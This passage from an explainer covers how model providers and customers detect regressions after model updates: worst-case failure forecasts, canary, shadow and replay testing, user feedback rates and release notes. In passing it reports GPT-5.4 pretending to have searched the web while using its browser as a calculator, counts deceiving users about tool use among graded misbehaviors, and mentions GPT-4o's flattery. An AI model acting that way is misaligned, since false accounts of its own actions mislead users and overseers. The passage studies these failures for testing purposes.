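Among the worst requests, the logarithm of the share that score above a given value tends to fall in a straight line as that value rises. Researchers extend this line to predict how bad the worst request will be in a larger set.

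Suppose a company tests 1,000 requests, the worst of which fails 1% of the time and the tenth worst 0.1%. These are roughly the worst in 1,000 and the worst in 100. Written as powers of ten, the rates are 10^(−2) and 10^(−3), so a tenfold increase in requests has multiplied the exponent by two-thirds. Two more tenfold increases give an exponent of −2 × 2/3 × 2/3, or −0.89. The worst of 100,000 requests would therefore fail about 13% of the time. (The full method fits the line to all ten requests.)

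When Jones and colleagues forecast how likely the worst request was to elicit dangerous information, they underestimated the risk 34% of the time. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the method tends to overestimate risk, which is the safer mistake, but can underestimate it if the test set misses a rare kind of request that often makes the model fail.

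A broken customs file is that kind of request, and a random test set of 1,000 requests would probably contain none. The forecast would then be based only on ordinary requests and could look reassuring. Schwarzer and Niekum reduced this error by fine-tuning models to fail in more predictable ways, but they already knew which rare kind of request to include in their experiments.

Even an accurate forecast gives only a failure rate. The company would learn that at least one of the next 100,000 requests is likely to fail, but not which one.

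### What each method needs

| Method | Can it find an unlisted request that fails? | What the tester must supply | Access to the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffing agent | Yes, if the agent happens to try that kind of request | Starting prompts | Text only |
| Fixed set of prompts | Yes, if the set contains enough of that kind | Prompts | Text only |
| Logit difference amplification | Sometimes, by making the fault easier to see | Prompts | Full token probabilities of both versions |
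| Diff Mining | Only clues to it | Documents | Full token probabilities of both versions |
| ALE | No | The request and a grader | Full token probabilities of both versions |
| Importance sampling with an altered model | No | The request and a grader | Weights |
| Forecast from the worst requests | No, it predicts only how often the worst one fails | Sample requests and a grader | Log probabilities, or many answers to each request |

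Methods that need full token probabilities can't be used with services that return only the top 5 to 20 log probabilities. Forecasting with text alone is possible but takes many samples. Jones and colleagues generated at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests when they tried it.

Most API customers must therefore rely on diffing agents and fixed sets of prompts. Many companies can afford the agents. If each of 50 investigations tries one new prompt per turn and takes five answers from each version, the search uses at most 5,000 answers, and the company also pays to run the agent. Any real difference the search finds should become a permanent test if somebody depends on the old behavior.

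Providers have the weights of both versions and can use every method in the table. They could also publish the differences they find, including ones that seem trivial. For example, a release note saying that the new version no longer ends its replies with a line break would not matter to most customers, but someone whose program joins replies together would know what to fix.

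## Releasing in stages and using reports from users

Tests and searches will miss some broken tasks, so the way a provider releases an update also matters. A gradual release limits how many people encounter a fault and keeps the old version available in case someone reports one.

### What each stage can catch

In a shadow run, the provider sends copies of real requests to the new version but doesn't show users its answers. This can reveal crashes, refusals, slow replies and malformed files without harming anyone, but it can't show how people react to the answers. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide for ordinary software, calls the method traffic teeing. It warns that the two versions can affect each other if they share resources such as a cache.

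A canary release gives the new version to a small share of users first. In an example from the guide, 5% of traffic goes to a version that fails 20% of requests. The overall error rate rises by only one point, which is easy to overlook, but the fault is obvious once engineers plot the two versions separately. *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, reports an estimate by the navigation app Waze that canaries can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services. Canaries probably prevent a smaller share of the faults that concern the freight company, because monitoring doesn't count a misplaced minus sign as an error.

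During a soak period, the provider holds the release at one stage so that slow faults have time to appear. For systems that process long jobs, Google advises running a canary for at least as long as one job takes. By the same reasoning, the soak period would have to last a month to cover a monthly report and a year to cover a yearly filing, and a year is longer than any provider is likely to wait.

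Rollback means returning users to the old version. It is quickest if the provider keeps both versions running and only has to redirect traffic, but that takes twice the hardware. Rollback doesn't find faults or correct work that people have already used. If the freight company sends the customs office a wrong file in January, a rollback in February doesn't correct that file.

Model providers have published little about how they stage releases. After its A/B test missed the flattery in the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would sometimes add an "alpha" phase for volunteers. After the Claude Code faults of spring 2026, Anthropic promised soak periods and gradual rollouts for any change that could make the model less capable. Neither company said how many users a stage includes or how long it lasts, so customers can't judge whether it would cover their tasks.

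### Why a canary misses rare tasks

Suppose a provider handles a million requests a day and sends 1% of them to the new version as a canary. A task that makes up one in 10,000 requests then appears in the canary once a day. Detecting a fall in its pass probability from 95% to 80% takes about 75 runs on each version, so the canary would have to last about 75 days.

The provider can shorten this wait by grading runs from the old version, which handles the task 99 times a day. If it grades a few thousand of those, about 30 runs in the canary are enough. Collecting them still takes a month, and somebody has to know about the task, pick out its requests and grade the answers. The same fall in the task's success rate lowers the canary's overall success rate by 0.0015 percentage points.

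A shadow run can be much faster, because it puts no user at risk and so needn't stay at 1%. If a simple rule can recognize the task, the provider can copy all 100 of the task's daily requests to the new version and collect 75 runs in 18 hours.

Neither method helps much with a yearly task. If a canary includes 1% of users for two weeks, somebody who runs a task on one random day a year has about a 1 in 2,600 chance of running it on the new version during the canary (14/365 × 0.01). The freight company always files in January, so a canary in June has no chance of including its task. Running each canary for a whole year isn't practical, because model providers release several updates a year and the canaries would overlap. Google strongly advises running only one at a time, because overlapping canaries make it hard to tell which change caused a fault.

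### Replaying last January's requests

A provider can test an updated model on requests that users sent before the update. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI replays old conversations to predict how often a new model will misbehave. OpenAI removes identifying details, cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and has the new model write the next answer. Model graders then count instances of 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as deceiving the user about tool use.

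Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. When the real rate of a misbehavior later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. Some forecasts of the rate itself were far off. For example, GPT-5.4 sometimes used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast for this was 1.7 times per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of that error to differences between the replay software and the live service.

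A provider would have to choose its conversations differently to find broken yearly tasks. OpenAI sampled at random, and a random million conversations have a 90% chance of missing something that occurs once in ten million. Williams and colleagues also found signs that the most recent traffic gives the best forecasts. That makes sense for overall rates, but traffic from June doesn't include filings that people make in January. A provider could replay recent traffic for its forecasts and add a separate set from the same weeks of the previous year, with extra requests in unusual formats and languages.

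The grading would also have to change, because a list of misbehaviors doesn't cover errors like a misplaced minus sign. The provider can compare each new answer with the stored one and review those that differ in substance. For tasks with many steps, *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* proposes checking whether the new model made the same observation and drew the same inference at each step, and whether it reached the same verdict at the end. Reviewers could then start with the cases whose verdicts changed.

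### Obstacles to replay

Privacy rules exclude many of the most useful requests. OpenAI replayed only conversations from users who allow it to use their data to improve its models. It left out all Enterprise and API traffic and, for technical reasons, conversations with file attachments. The freight company's job would be missing because it runs through the API, and so would the same job done by an accountant who attached the ledger in ChatGPT.

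A provider may also have deleted last January's requests. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of Claude conversations, used rated conversations to study changes over time because ordinary ones can't be kept as long. Customers who kept their own requests can replay them. A provider could also offer to store chosen requests for 13 months and run them on each new version, showing the results only to the customer.

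Replay can be dangerous if a task uses tools, because a model that replays a request to refund a customer may pay the refund again. Williams and colleagues avoided this by having another model simulate the tools' outputs. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff and had a third model try to tell real sessions from simulated ones. At first, the third model mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing, once the simulator had the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool outputs and read-only access to network services.

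But a realistic reply can contain errors, such as an invented exchange rate, so exact tasks like the customs file still need the recorded replies.

Old conversations can also be out of date, because the earlier answers in them came from the old model and the new one might have taken the conversation in another direction. In OpenAI's study, this mattered less than the software differences. Without those differences, the largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. As in the freight company's test, the replay also has to supply that January's date and rules.

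### Choosing who tries the update first

Providers can give a canary to customers known to run rare tasks, as well as to random users. In October, the accounting-software company could invite 20 such customers to run four of last January's files each on the new version, while their real work stays on the old one. That would give it 80 runs in an afternoon. The company should approach these customers directly, because a volunteer phase like OpenAI's might attract people who enjoy trying new models but miss those with odd file formats. It still needs the random users, who may run tasks that nobody has listed.

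The old version should also stay available for one full cycle of the task after the new one comes out. For yearly tasks that means about 13 months, which leaves time for a late filing and a comparison, though providers' retirement dates don't guarantee that long. Keeping an old model running for a few customers ties up expensive hardware, but a provider could load it only on request, since someone who needs it once a year can wait a few hours.

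### How many users report a fault

Few users give feedback, even when it takes one click. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) reports that 372 developers using a coding assistant inside Google rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns over nine weeks, or 0.6%. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports that users of a public website that reviews research papers with AI downvoted 1.0% of 27,587 comments. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports 65 clicks on "dislike" in 40,000 sessions with a Chinese chat assistant.

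These figures are shares of all answers, good and bad, so they don't show how many faults go unreported. Hong and colleagues' data allow a rough guess, since they also include 199 typed complaints, 187 dismissals, 756 cases in which the user skimmed the answer and moved on, and 15,110 repeated or rephrased requests. With the "dislike" clicks, that makes 16,317 signals. If each one marked a bad answer, users clicked "dislike" on 0.4% of bad answers, and did so, complained or dismissed the answer in 2.8% of cases. The true shares are probably higher, since people also repeat requests for other reasons.

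People stay silent for various reasons. In a May 2023 survey reported in *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024), 34.6% of the ChatGPT users who explained why they hadn't sent feedback didn't know they could, and 26.9% lacked the time or interest. Some of the people interviewed for *Feedback by Design* (2026) rewrote the prompt instead because it was easier. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) found no feedback mechanism in eight of the 40 popular products they inspected for *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*.

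If each affected user reports a fault with probability r, independently of the others, the chance that n affected users send no report is:

P(no report) = (1 − r)^n

With an assumed r of 2%, this gives:

| Affected users | Average number of reports | Chance of no report | Chance of at most one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 98% | 100% |
| 50 | 1 | 36% | 74% |
| 200 | 4 | 2% | 9% |

A team that investigates only after a second report would miss about three-quarters of breaks that affect 50 users, so even a single report about a rare task is worth investigating. The reporting rate r also depends on whether users notice the fault. If only one user in ten notices, r can't exceed 10%, however good the reporting form is.

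Providers can look for signs of trouble that users don't report. Nam and colleagues had a model judge the mood of developers' follow-up messages. The model found a positive or negative signal in about 8% of turns and agreed with human reviewers on 75% of a sample. This works for chats, but not for the freight company's program, which sends one request a year and no follow-up messages. For such tasks, a better sign is how much people edit an output before they use it, if the software can record that.

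### A procedure for handling reports

1. Record the model name, date, settings, system prompt and request number with every output. If a customs bill arrives in April, the freight company can then tell which version wrote the January file.

2. Make it obvious where to report a broken task. When Frik and colleagues tested a feedback form with 13 eBay users, some who had a technical or serious problem ignored the thumbs icons, which they took to be only for voting, and looked for a menu or customer support. Most liked having a short list of common problems as well as a text box. "This used to work" would be a useful addition to such a list.

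3. Ask for an example that somebody else can run: the input, the output, what is wrong with it, and when the task last worked. Without such questions, feedback tends to be vague, like the request to "improve the flow" in *Feedback by Design*. A report can also solve a privacy problem. The rules that slowed Anthropic's 2025 investigation apply particularly to conversations that users haven't submitted as feedback, according to a passage that Willison quotes. If the data are confidential, the customer can replace the names and amounts and check that the task still fails.

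4. Run the example about 20 times on each version, with the recorded settings. If only the new version fails often, the update probably broke the task. If both fail, the model may always have been unreliable at it, or the rules may have changed. If neither fails, the cause may lie in the harness or in a single faulty server, so the report should stay open. A person should check the outputs before anyone rejects a report. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a model judge tended to prefer answers written without the user's feedback to answers that took it into account.

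5. Group reports by task, and rank the groups by expected loss instead of by the number of reports. One report about the customs file should come before 40 about birthday verses. It helps to note the platform too. During its 2025 faults, Anthropic received "a confusing mix of reports" because each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes.

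6. Turn every confirmed break into a permanent test. Then search the logs for other customers who have run the task since the update, and warn them. If 2% of affected users report a fault, one report may stand for about 50 people, some of whom may still have time to correct their files.

### Why public complaint trackers are weak evidence

Forum threads and websites that collect complaints can't replace this procedure, because they show how many people complained but not how many used the model without trouble. If chance failures prompt 100 posts about an unchanged model, a real break that affects 50 people would add about one more, even if 2% of them posted.

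The people who complain also differ from those who don't. *Who's in Charge?* warns that users who rate Claude's answers are self-selected, so rates among them don't apply to general traffic, although trends over time can still be informative. Trends on a public tracker are harder to trust, because one popular post can prompt many others.

A public complaint is much more useful when it includes data. In 2026, Stella Laurenzo published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. According to InfoQ (2026), the analysis showed that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. Anthropic's account didn't confirm all of her claims, but they were specific enough for engineers to check. A provider should search public complaints for examples it can run and pay little attention to how many complaints there are.

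### What release notes should contain

Good release notes help users connect a fault with an update. OpenAI admitted that it hadn't proactively announced the GPT-4o update because it expected the change to be subtle, and that it had included too little information in its release notes. It promised to list known limitations in future, even for small updates. Jethwa, a commentator interviewed by LeadDev about Anthropic's 2026 account, said providers should explain what changed, when, who was affected and how they will prevent a repeat.

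For people with rare tasks, the notes should also include the exact model names affected and whether the weights, the system prompt or the serving software changed. They should cover which kinds of task got worse, by how much, and how to keep the old behavior and until when. An invented entry that the freight company could act on in June might read: "From 9 June, this alias points to a new snapshot. In our tests, files with a minus sign after the amount were correct 88% of the time, down from 99%. The previous snapshot remains available until July next year."

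The notes should also list what the provider tested. "No known regressions" means little to the freight company if the provider tested only English chat and programming. Providers have good reason to keep private any details of their safety filters that could help people evade them, but they can still publish the date of each change. A customer whose task fails in January would then know which updates to investigate.
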